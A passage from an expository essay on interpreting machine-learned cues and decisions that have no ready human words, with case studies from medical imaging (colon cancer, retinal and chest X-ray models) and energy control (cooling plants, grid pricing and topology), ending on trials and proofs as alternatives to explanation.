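Many weak cues, each perhaps with an ordinary name, may add up to a strong prediction. In that case, there would be no short explanation. But a single faint texture across the whole image would produce much the same results, and these experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities. Banerjee and colleagues think that differences in scanners or technicians' habits are not enough to explain the accuracy, but they found no specific feature that does.

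They also took a network that had learned to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The resulting model identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, although nobody had trained the frozen part to recognise race. This shows that information about race was available in the original network, but not that the network used it to diagnose disease, because a network can represent something without acting on it. If such a network misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist who looked at the same X-rays could not tell.

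### A name for a sign of danger in colon cancer

To find words for such a cue, researchers have to isolate it, show it to people, agree on a name, and then test whether people who know the name can use it. The most complete example comes from colorectal cancer.

Doctors who have removed a tumour want to know how likely the patient is to die of it, because this affects whether chemotherapy is worthwhile. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of 3,652 cases, without specifying which features to use. Its AUC for survival after five years was about 0.70 in two further groups of patients. Its predictions were far from certain, but they added to what doctors could predict from the usual information.

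The researchers first tried to explain the network's risk scores with the usual information, such as the patient's age, the depth of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes. Together these accounted for only 18% of the variation in the scores. So they cut the slides into small patches and used a different network, which judges how alike two images are, to sort the patches into 200 groups. The amount of each group in a patient's slides accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation. Ten of the groups accounted for about 60%.

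Three pathologists then described examples from those ten groups. In the group with by far the highest average risk score, small clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells lay next to fat. The researchers called this the tumour-adipose feature. To test whether people could recognise it, they showed 200 patches to two pathologists and three non-pathologists. All five were right between 87% and 95.5% of the time, and the pathologists did no better than the others.

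This feature alone predicted survival almost as well as the whole network in the second group of patients, with an AUC of 0.682 versus 0.686. The gap was larger in the first group (0.661 versus 0.698). The feature is therefore a good justification for expecting a poor outcome. Whether it explains the network's predictions is less certain, because the features were defined using a different network's measure of similarity, and two scores can predict survival equally well while differing for individual patients. Still, this feature tracked the network's scores more closely than any of the other 199.

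*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested the named feature at a different hospital. Two pathologists in Italy studied examples of the feature, then examined glass slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. They graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

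The pathologists chose the same one of the four grades in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%. Because most patients did not have widespread disease of this type, two people could agree often by luck, so researchers also report a score called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.69. That implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly two thirds of cases, and that the pathologists achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over chance. The same paper cites κ values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for the invasion of small vessels by tumour cells, a sign that pathologists already look for routinely.

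After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.23 to 2.85. Patients who had the feature in only one or several places had no clear increase in risk. Only 36 patients died of the cancer itself, so the link with those deaths was less certain. L'Imperio and colleagues had planned to compare patients who had the feature in several places or more with patients who had it in one place or none. For deaths from the cancer, that comparison was not statistically significant, but the link with the widespread feature was.

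The pathologists can identify patients at higher risk by looking for tumour cells next to fat, but nobody yet knows the biological reason for the link.

### Teaching people to see what the network found

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a small set of retinal photographs to predict a patient's sex. They chose sex because most image collections record it, although clinics don't need a machine to determine it. Heatmaps highlighted the optic disc and the vessels, as before. The researchers also used a program to alter photographs so that the network's "male" or "female" response was as strong as possible. The "male" versions acquired tube-like structures that resembled thick vessels, and their discs looked sharper and stood out more.

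The researchers used these pictures to make 14 specific guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ, rather than treating the pictures as an explanation. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs. Nine of the differences appeared, and five of those appeared again in another 400 photographs. Men's retinal vessels were longer in total, with more branches and more junctions. In men, vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

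The measurements did not show that men have larger, brighter or sharper optic discs, though a team that relied only on the pictures would have reported all three. The differences that the measurements did show were smaller in the second set of photographs. Men had 13% more junctions than women in the first 100 photographs and 5% more in the next 400.

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one man's retina and one woman's and had to pick the man's. Next, they trained for about 15 minutes with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs, seeing the right answer after each choice.

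| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Choosing between a man's and a woman's photograph is the task that the AUC describes, so these percentages can be compared with the networks' scores. The small network that inspired the lesson scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs, and people did about as well. The network that Poplin and colleagues trained on far more data scored 0.97. If the photographs were comparable, the lesson brought people only about a third of the way from guessing to that score.

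It is also unclear how much the words contributed. If measurements follow bell curves, a difference of d standard deviations between men and women lets someone pick the right photograph with probability

Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The most informative of the five features, the number of junctions, had a d of about 0.3 in the last 400 photographs, which gives 58%. All five together would give 65% if they were independent of each other, and they are not, since a retina with more junctions usually has more branches. People did at least as well as that. They may have seen the features better than the software measured them, or they may have picked up something unnamed from the practice pairs. Every participant had both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment can't separate the two.

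The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that normally takes long practice. Once researchers identified the distinguishing feature and explained it, beginners quickly matched the professionals. In both cases, the hard part was apparently finding the cue.

### Drawing what the classifier responds to

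Heatmaps show a location, and the altered photographs of the retina changed many things at once. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to separate the changes. They worked with eight predictions from photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays, and followed four steps:

1. They trained a classifier to make the prediction and continued only if it was accurate.
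2. They trained a generator, a network that produces images, to redraw each picture so that it looked like the original and received the same answer from the classifier.
3. They turned each of the generator's internal settings up and down and kept the settings that changed the classifier's answer most.
4. They showed a panel the same picture with one setting high and then low, and asked what had changed and why it might matter.

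This is better evidence than a caption, because the researchers know that the change affects the classifier. The name is still a human judgement about what changed. The panel included engineers and social scientists, but relied on one ophthalmologist and one radiologist for the medical descriptions.

Many of the changes were signs doctors already knew. The veins in the retina widened for smoking, the small arteries narrowed for high blood pressure, and the heart grew for an abnormal chest X-ray. The method can therefore recover cues that people have words for.

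One change could be described in words and was apparently new. Paler eyelid edges made the classifier more likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which other studies had linked to diabetes. This hypothesis still needs to be tested in patients, and Lang and colleagues warn against using the sign alone for screening.

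The results for sex were confusing. Vessels in the layer beneath the retina became more visible as the classifier's answer moved towards "male", the opposite of what earlier research suggested. The panel suspected that men and women in this collection differed in something else, such as short-sightedness. The teaching study did not test the visibility of these vessels. It did find a darker ring around men's optic discs, which fits fairly well with the stronger green and blue tones that the hand measurements had found in women. Otherwise, the three approaches mostly found different cues.

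For race, the method produced three candidate cues: how clearly the skeleton showed, the volume of the upper lungs, and the height of the collarbones. The panel thought the last two were probably confounders, factors that happened to correlate with race in the data. They linked lung volume to chronic lung disease and to social and environmental conditions. They linked collarbone height to whether the hospital had taken the X-ray at the bedside, but the effect ran opposite to what they expected. The skeleton can't be the whole answer either, since Banerjee and colleagues had dimmed the bones with almost no loss of accuracy, so the named cues do not yet explain the prediction.

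In some cases the panel could see the change between two pictures but could not describe it. Lang and colleagues report this as a limitation and note that a generator can produce unrealistic images if a setting is moved too far. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* later applied diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, to microscope slides. More realistic pictures would make it easier to judge whether a change the panel cannot describe is a real pattern or an error in the generated image.

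### When the cue comes from the clinic

The same method exposed cues unrelated to the body. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Adding thicker, darker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict a low level. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The classifier could score well by identifying these women, but it would do worse on a man with anaemia or a woman without make-up.

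In a less obvious example, changing the exposure of a chest X-ray moved the classifier's answer towards "abnormal". The panel suspected that portable X-ray machines were the reason. Hospitals use them at the bedside for patients too ill to move, and their images vary more in exposure. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise which machine took the picture, and so to rely indirectly on a doctor's earlier judgement that the patient was very ill.

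A fluent label could easily hide this. Suppose a language model wrote a short description of what a group of wrongly exposed X-rays had in common. If it had learned from radiologists' reports, it would probably mention fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. The description might be accurate, because many of those patients were ill. A doctor who read it would have no reason to consider the X-ray machine.

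In the colon cancer study, ten groups of patches helped to explain the network's scores. Pathologists described one of them, number 122, as "out of focus regions; predominantly low-grade tumor with tubule formation". Its patches had an average risk score of −0.86, the same as patches from polyps and well below the −0.46 of ordinary tumour patches. Low-grade tumours grow less aggressively, so a low score is appropriate. But if the blur also lowers the score, a badly focused scanner could make a dangerous tumour look safe. If the pathologists had written only "low-grade tumour", readers would have had no hint of this possible problem.

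The association between this group and the network's scores was statistically reliable in only one of the two sets of patients, so the blur may be harmless. Researchers could test this by blurring sharp patches of aggressive tumour and checking whether the network's score falls.

Testing a classifier at another hospital will catch some of these cues, such as one hospital's film markers, but not all. It might not expose the eyeliner, since women wear make-up in other cities too. The networks that predicted race also worked well on other hospitals' X-rays. A cue can be reliable across hospitals even though doctors would not want a diagnosis to depend on it.

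Another safeguard is to let people give a group of images a non-medical name. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, two independent teams of retinal specialists reviewed groups of eye scans that a network had sorted without human labels. For each group, they saw ten random images from different patients and suggested up to three features that most of the images shared. They could answer "poor image quality." Having two teams also helps, because a name that only one team suggests may reflect that team more than the images.

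### What has reached patients

Later colon cancer studies support a role for fat. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups and found direct contact between tumour and fat cells more often in patients a network had rated high-risk. *Deep Learning Analysis of the Adipose Tissue and the Prediction of Prognosis* used a network to measure how much fat appeared on the slides and found that patients with more of it died sooner. This is only indirect support, because it measured total fat rather than fat beside tumour cells. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used a similar approach to study the spread of cancer to lymph nodes, and found machine-learned features associated with it even after accounting for known risk factors.

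Some of the newest clinical results involve computer-calculated scores, which don't require doctors to learn a new sign. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* reports interim results from a Dutch study presented in 2025. The tool, which combines a pathologist's findings with an AI score, classed nearly half the patients as low-risk, and their survival was favourable without chemotherapy. In May 2026, CancerNetwork described a program that measures features of the tissue in and around a tumour. Combined with a blood test for tumour DNA, it improved predictions for patients from an earlier trial.

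Such scores could change treatment without anyone naming what the software detects. They may also be more precise than a pathologist who uses a microscope to assign one of four grades. But they leave doctors dependent on the software, whereas the two pathologists in Italy needed only a lesson and their own slides. Among the newly named cues discussed here, the tumour-adipose feature has the best evidence in patients, because people scored it themselves and their scores predicted survival. The retinal features also passed a fair test, but only for identifying a fact that every patient can tell the doctor.

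*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) trained networks to predict sex from the retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease. The networks did unusually well given how few images they were trained on, and the researchers suggest that the disease itself may look different in men and women. If so, the cues that reveal sex, which have no clinical use in healthy eyes, could help doctors understand how the disease develops.

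### Missing examples and missing words

No ophthalmologist could tell a man's retina from a woman's, so a system trained on ophthalmologists' reports would have had no example to copy. The cues that researchers have found so far can be described in plain English, such as "longer vessels" and "a darker area around the disc". It is still unknown whether the same is true of whatever took the larger network to 0.97.

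Pathologists had long judged how dangerous colon tumours were and had written many reports about them. A system that copied those reports would have given the usual reasons, which accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. Pathologists had no term for one pattern until somebody sorted the patches and looked at them, but they could build one from words they already used every day.

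Eyeliner was missing from medical vocabulary in another sense. It is an everyday word, but a list of clinical concepts would leave it out, and doctors don't cite make-up as a reason for diagnosing anaemia. An explanation limited to medical terms would have failed here because it couldn't mention eyeliner, regardless of how deep the machine's knowledge was.

Models' ability to identify race from X-rays fits neither description well. Radiologists can't do the task, so there are no human examples, but supplying the candidate words hasn't solved the problem. The models may be using too many small differences to describe briefly, or one pattern that nobody has isolated.

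The changes that the panel could see but not describe are the best candidates for concepts that have no word. Because ophthalmologists can see these changes, they may be able to learn to recognise them from examples, as the chess grandmasters did with AlphaZero's positions. Lang and colleagues did not report trying this.

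## Why are decisions about energy systems hard to put into words?

A pathologist can circle a patch of tissue on a slide before anyone has a name for it, but an engineer in a cooling plant often has nothing similar to point to. If she asks why the controller cooled the water in the towers to 20 degrees instead of 22, the answer is a balance between numbers. The towers use slightly more power, the chillers use rather less, and total power use falls as long as the weather and the demand for cooling stay within certain ranges.

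*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a real controller of this kind, which DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested in two commercial facilities. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings using 50 measurements, which engineers had selected from 176. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on their consequences, such as the temperature of the water supply. Its choices also had effects over different lengths of time. A change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but stopping a chiller was safe only if the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, because the plant's rules didn't allow it to be restarted sooner.

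The people who ran these buildings could not easily put their own knowledge into words either. Facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether it broke a rule, but they struggled to list all the rules in advance. One limit on a temperature t₁, once written down, had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂)))),

where the other symbols stand for measurements and for values that the manager could change. This rule came from people, and it is already hard to say aloud.

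### A price that explains a strange decision

People have invented words for some numerical decisions, such as those made in running a power grid. Suppose identical lines join three points, which engineers call buses, in a triangle. Plant A at bus 1 produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B at bus 2 for $50. Customers at bus 3 need 240 megawatts (MW). The line from bus 1 to bus 3 can carry at most 150 MW.

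Nobody can choose the route that the power takes. When a plant at one corner supplies another corner, two thirds of the power flows along the direct line and one third goes the long way round, because the detour is twice as long. If plant A supplied everything, it would put 160 MW on a line that can carry 150. Plant B therefore has to help. The cheapest plan uses as much of A as the line allows:

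A + B = 240 and ⅔A + ⅓B = 150,

which gives A = 210 and B = 30. The table shows how the plan changes if demand rises by 1 MW, or if the line could carry 1 MW more.

| Situation | Plant A | Plant B | Flow from bus 1 to bus 3 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 210 MW | 30 MW | 150 MW | $5,700 |
| Demand rises to 241 MW | 209 MW | 32 MW | 150 MW | $5,780 |
| Line limit rises to 151 MW | 213 MW | 27 MW | 151 MW | $5,610 |

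When customers want one more megawatt, the cheap plant reduces its output by one megawatt and the expensive plant raises its output by two. The extra megawatt costs $80, which is more than either plant charges. Someone who saw only the two plants' settings might suspect a fault.

The last row explains the decision. One more megawatt of room on the line would save $90, and engineers call this saving the line's shadow price. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?*, a guide from a firm that monitors electricity markets, defines it as the change in total production cost from relieving a limit by one megawatt. The cost of supplying one more megawatt at any bus is then

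20 + 90 × s,

where s is the share of a megawatt sent there from bus 1 that crosses the full line. For bus 3, s is ⅔ and the cost is $80. For bus 2, s is ⅓ and the cost is $50, exactly what plant B charges.

An operator who knows the number 90, which no meter in the grid shows, can say why plant A slowed down and predict what another five megawatts would cost at either bus. A coined term and a short calculation explain a puzzling decision, much as the idea of temperature makes a list of molecules unnecessary.

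### Where the prices stop helping

Even a network with only three buses can behave counterintuitively. In a university tutorial, Hedman (2025) works through several triangular networks, including one in which meeting an extra megawatt of demand requires plant A to produce one megawatt less and plant B two megawatts more. In another, supplying one more megawatt costs $125, although the most expensive plant's price is $100. In a third, using one more megawatt at one bus lowers the total cost by $50. Raising the limits on two lines can also reduce the total cost while the price at one bus rises from $50 to $85 and no price falls.

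A shadow price also holds only for limited changes. In the triangle, each extra megawatt of capacity on the line saves $90 until the limit reaches 160 MW. Beyond that, more capacity saves nothing because Plant A can already supply everyone. If several lines are full, the formula needs a term for each one, some positive and some negative.

Real grids have far more limits. Holzer, Chen and colleagues (2019) described a calculation for a large US electricity market with 50,000 buses, 10,000 monitored lines and other connections, 1,000 possible failures and 36 time periods. Checking every monitored connection under every failure in every period takes 360 million checks. Most of these limits have slack, so their price is zero, and an explanation based on prices can still be short on a quiet day. On a difficult day, hundreds of prices may matter at once, which makes the list too long to follow.

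Decisions to switch something on or off cause a different problem. Suppose plant C must supply 20 MW. It can produce up to 100 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour, but also costs $1,000 an hour whenever it is on. Below a price of $60, C loses money at any output, so its owner would rather switch it off. Above $60, the owner would rather run it at full output. No price makes 20 MW the owner's best choice, even if that output is best for the grid.

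In electricity markets, prices that support the cheapest schedule generally do not exist, according to *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025), so market operators make side payments to some plants. *Pricing Discrete and Nonlinear Markets With Semidefinite Relaxations* (2026) notes that nonlinear physical limits can also prevent such prices from existing. Researchers are still inventing prices for other limits, including one for short-circuit current in *Pricing Short-Circuit Current via a Primal-Dual Formulation for Preserving Integrality Constraints* (2025). These new prices add to the vocabulary for explaining decisions, but because a chiller is either on or off, prices alone can't fully explain why a controller stopped one.

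A program that solves the triangle as a set of equations and limits produces the shadow price along with the plan, but a neural network controller trained by trial and error usually produces only the plan. The limits shaped its weights through penalties during training, and no number inside it has to represent a shadow price. The engineer could loosen a limit in a simulator and see how much energy the controller saves. But if the limit isn't among the controller's inputs, its decisions won't change, and she will learn nothing about how the limit influenced them.

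### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google published results from a system that recommended settings for cooling a data centre. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that they trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict

PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by the computers.

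Power usage effectiveness (PUE) would be 1 if only the computers used energy. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommendations that would break a limit. In live tests, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Evans and Gao argued that engineers had missed these savings because equipment, operators and weather affect one another in ways that formulas and intuition often don't capture.

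Operators carried out the system's recommendations by hand and learned from them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that one lesson was to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But following the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the system could act without them.

The 2018 version controlled the data centre's cooling directly. Every five minutes it chose from billions of possible actions, discarding those whose results it could not predict with confidence. It then checked its choice against limits the operators had set, and the data centre's local control system checked it again. Operators could take back control at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%.

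Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was impressed that the system learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This lesson and the advice about spreading the load can each be explained in a sentence using familiar words and concepts, even if operators had not done either before and their logbooks contained no example to copy.

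Both lessons give only a direction. An operator can't work out from "Make colder water in winter" how cold the water should be at three o'clock on a damp afternoon, and much of the saving may depend on getting that temperature right. A chart or formula might convey the right setting better than a sentence.

These results are weak evidence that the system was superhuman. The 30% figure compares the sites with their own past, when operators and fixed rules ran them, so other changes at the sites may have contributed. Neither announcement describes a comparison with the best operators under the same conditions. There is also some doubt about whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning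 method as similar to it.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Their system, BCOOLER, used ten neural networks to predict how much energy a proposed set of settings would use and whether it would break a limit. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 candidate sets and removed those it predicted would break a limit. It usually chose the remaining set with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain option to collect data.

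Unless the system was experimenting in this way, its design gives the engineer one faithful answer, which is that the chosen settings scored better than the other candidates. She could even look up the runner-up and its predicted energy use. But she still wouldn't know why the networks predicted those numbers.

The trials took place at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, BCOOLER alternated with Trane's rule-based controller, usually a day at a time. In hours with similar weather and cooling load, BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. But the rules were still coarse, so the trials don't show how BCOOLER would compare with an expert who adjusted the plant by hand.

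The researchers used rules based on expert knowledge and past data, instead of BCOOLER's networks, to decide how many chillers to run, because that decision has such long-lasting effects. An engineer at one of these sites who asked why a chiller had stopped could therefore look up the rule.

The networks also had to pass tests based on human knowledge. An early version predicted energy use well without using the proposed settings, because the old controller had rarely varied them and the other measurements were enough. The researchers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what experts expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The researchers collected a few dozen such relationships and decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by how well it matched them. This made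 the controller safer and easier to understand, but it also favoured models that matched what people already believed.

The researchers could describe two of BCOOLER's improvements in words. One was that it often made the water from the cooling towers colder than the old rules did. The towers then used more power and the chillers less, and total consumption tended to be lower. The best balance depends on the load, the temperature, the humidity and how much equipment is running, so the explanation of any particular setting is a calculation.

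The other improvement was to set a chiller to 47°F, which at first looked like a violation because the water supply was not allowed to exceed 45°F. BCOOLER chose this setting when the chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor in the main pipe, so the water in the pipe would be at 45°F, within the limit. The decision is easy to explain once somebody compares the two sensors. But an engineer who thought 47°F was simply an efficient setting might recalibrate the chiller's sensor and then find the supply too warm.

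Luo and colleagues found both patterns by comparing BCOOLER's choices with the old controller's. The patterns are good descriptions of what BCOOLER did and why that saved energy, but the researchers did not trace either pattern through the networks.

### Rerouting power through the grid

The operators of a high-voltage grid have to keep every line below the load at which it overheats, keep the voltage in a safe range, and match supply to demand. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that operators usually relieve an overloaded line by paying plants to change their output, as in the triangle. They can also reroute power almost for free by switching lines off or changing which conductor each piece of equipment connects to inside a substation. There are so many combinations that existing optimisation methods struggle with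 large grids, and operators often rely on experience.

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network", in which programs control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The first grid had 14 substations and 20 lines. By late 2020 the programs could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, and in one track an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times.

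In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report the 2020 results on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and getting through a week without a blackout scores 80. A team from Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.3 and 51.1. A simple program that simulated 200 promising actions and used no machine learning came second in the renewable energy track, with 49.3. The top learning programs also simulated their actions before taking them.

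The paper's abstract calls one performance "super-human", while the main text describes "seemingly super-human moves". The scores compare programs only with one another and with doing nothing, so they don't show whether the best program would beat an experienced operator. In some scenarios, every program failed. The claim of superhuman performance may be true, especially for long sequences of switches, but the evidence is much weaker than chess engines' record against grandmasters.

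Such decisions are hard to explain because they can involve long sequences of changes. The three best programs usually changed one substation and then waited, but one of them sometimes made up to 15 changes in a row, involving as many as seven substations. A single step in such a sequence may do nothing useful by itself, so any explanation of it has to describe what the later steps will achieve.

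In the next round, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), programs had to warn a human operator before they failed. The two best programs avoided a blackout in 16 of 24 scenarios. An alarm can help the operator know when to take over, but it doesn't explain the program's decisions.

More recent programs perform much better on the original small grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (*Learning to Run Power Networks*, 2026) used a method based on AlphaZero, which simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. It kept the grid running for an average of 98.4% of each 28-day scenario, compared with 10.5% when no action was taken. This nearly solves the benchmark, but the benchmark has only 14 substations while real transmission grids have thousands, and again no operators took part.

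Two of their findings are encouraging for efforts to explain these decisions. Programs that saw only how heavily each line was loaded learned faster and more consistently than programs that received every available measurement. A version whose search used no learned guidance still survived for about 90% of the time. If the program's performance comes mostly from simulation, an operator can inspect the simulated futures and check a short reason such as "Without this switch, the northern line will overload in twenty minutes."

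### What operators see

A system's efficiency doesn't matter if an operator distrusts it and turns it off. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) makes this point about facility managers, who are legally responsible for safety and comfort and may have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. They can use several kinds of explanation tools.

A feature score is a number for how much an input contributed to a prediction. The popular method SHAP is based on adding the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each addition changes the prediction, and averaging over every possible order. Suppose cool air and a half-empty building together reduce predicted consumption by 10 kilowatts, but neither has any effect alone. In each order, the input added second accounts for the whole reduction, so SHAP gives each an average of 5. It would give the same scores if each input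 independently reduced the prediction by 5 kilowatts. The operator can't tell from the scores that the reduction disappears when the building fills up.

A counterfactual describes a small change that would have led to a different result. In the triangle, one example is "if the line could carry 160 MW, plant B would not run". This is true, short and useful, but it omits that the next megawatt will cost $80. Another danger in a cooling plant is that a tool may suggest changing one reading that can't change alone. For example, more water can't flow through a pipe without affecting the pressure.

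Language models can make such tools easier to use. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a program that forecasts an office building's electricity use. The user types a question, and the language model chooses which calculation to run, such as SHAP, a counterfactual or a what-if test. The best model chose exactly the right calculations for 93% to 94% of test questions. The answer's content therefore comes from calculations on the forecasting program, whereas a model trained on operators' explanations could imitate the way they talk.

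Three energy specialists each answered five questions with an ordinary dashboard and then five similar ones with the assistant. Together they got 14 of 15 answers right with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant, but practice could explain the difference because everyone used the dashboard first. All three gave the assistant top marks for ease of use, though two were more reserved about trusting its outputs. The forecasting program used only three kinds of input (indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and past consumption), and the method that produced it searches for a mathematical formula. The test is therefore weak evidence about explaining a controller like BCOOLER, which used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings.

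A conversation also depends on the person asking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) analysed how 85 people with different levels of expertise used ChatGPT to manage a building's energy. It raises the concern that very long answers may discourage people from asking more questions, especially if they know little about AI.

Another approach is to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to imitate the controller. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this with a network that controlled the small competition grid. They recorded its choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and trained a tree with 100 possible endings to reproduce them. The tree picked the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test cases and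 one of its top three in 99.9%.

When the researchers scrambled different inputs to see which ones mattered, they found that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were connected. Their high agreement is therefore not good evidence that the tree explains the network, and an operator who used the tree to find out why the network had acted would probably get the wrong reason. High agreement was also fairly easy to achieve, because the network favoured a few actions. One branch near the top of the tree covered 89.6% of the training cases and had a single action as its main prediction.

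The tree also controlled the grid better, completing the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test scenarios, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose at random between similar actions, whereas the tree always made the same choice. An operator could therefore discard the network and use the tree, whose tests are the actual reasons for its actions. However, the tree would still need separate safety checks, because in one scenario it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. It is also unclear whether such a small tree could run a large grid.

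Grid operators have begun to use GridOptions, a tool that presents several possible actions rather than one recommendation, gives evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid. The evidence can help justify a choice, but it doesn't show how the software found the options. The operator can still explain her own reasons for choosing one.

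## What can people rely on when no explanation is available?

An engineer who can't find out why the controller switched off a chiller can still check whether the plant uses less power than before, whether the water could ever get too warm, and whether anyone would notice if the controller got worse. Trials, proofs, fixed limits, monitoring and simpler models can answer such questions. Each can replace an explanation for some purposes, but not all.

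### Measuring the results

A trial can compare results with and without a system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without seeing an AI system's prediction. The group that used the AI first was chosen at random, and the groups later swapped. Before the swap, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.48 times as high with the AI as without it.

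The trial also measured how often pathologists followed wrong AI predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. The AI probably caused far fewer than 93 errors, because accuracy fell with the AI in only 32 readings. Many of the other cases may have been hard enough that pathologists would have misdiagnosed them without the AI.

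Testing the people and the system together is important. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own.

The philosopher Alex London thinks careful testing matters more than explanation in medicine, which already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more of the breast would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false.

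In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make a similar argument about paracetamol. People trust it because of clinical trials and because they trust the regulators and doctors who endorse it. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable AI model without an explanation if there are good ethical reasons for the way its use distributes benefits and harms.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparison with drugs is misleading. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because those machines can fail in ways the operator has to understand. AI can also become unreliable when its input data change. A new scanner doesn't change a paracetamol tablet, but it does change the data received by a network that reads the scans, so a trial's result can go out of date even if nobody alters the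 network. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* also treats opacity as a problem mainly where it may stop a model from working in new settings or lead to worse joint decisions by doctor and machine.

A trial can't show whether a particular decision is correct either. If a system is right for 98 patients in 100, a patient who doubts her diagnosis still doesn't know whether she is one of the other two.

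### Proofs and fixed limits

Even a large trial covers only some of the situations a system might meet, while a formal proof can cover all of them. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Pushmeet Kohli compared the method to describing a room by its walls, floor and ceiling, which enclose infinitely many points. To prove something about a network, researchers likewise set boundaries around a whole set of inputs and work out the resulting boundaries on the outputs.

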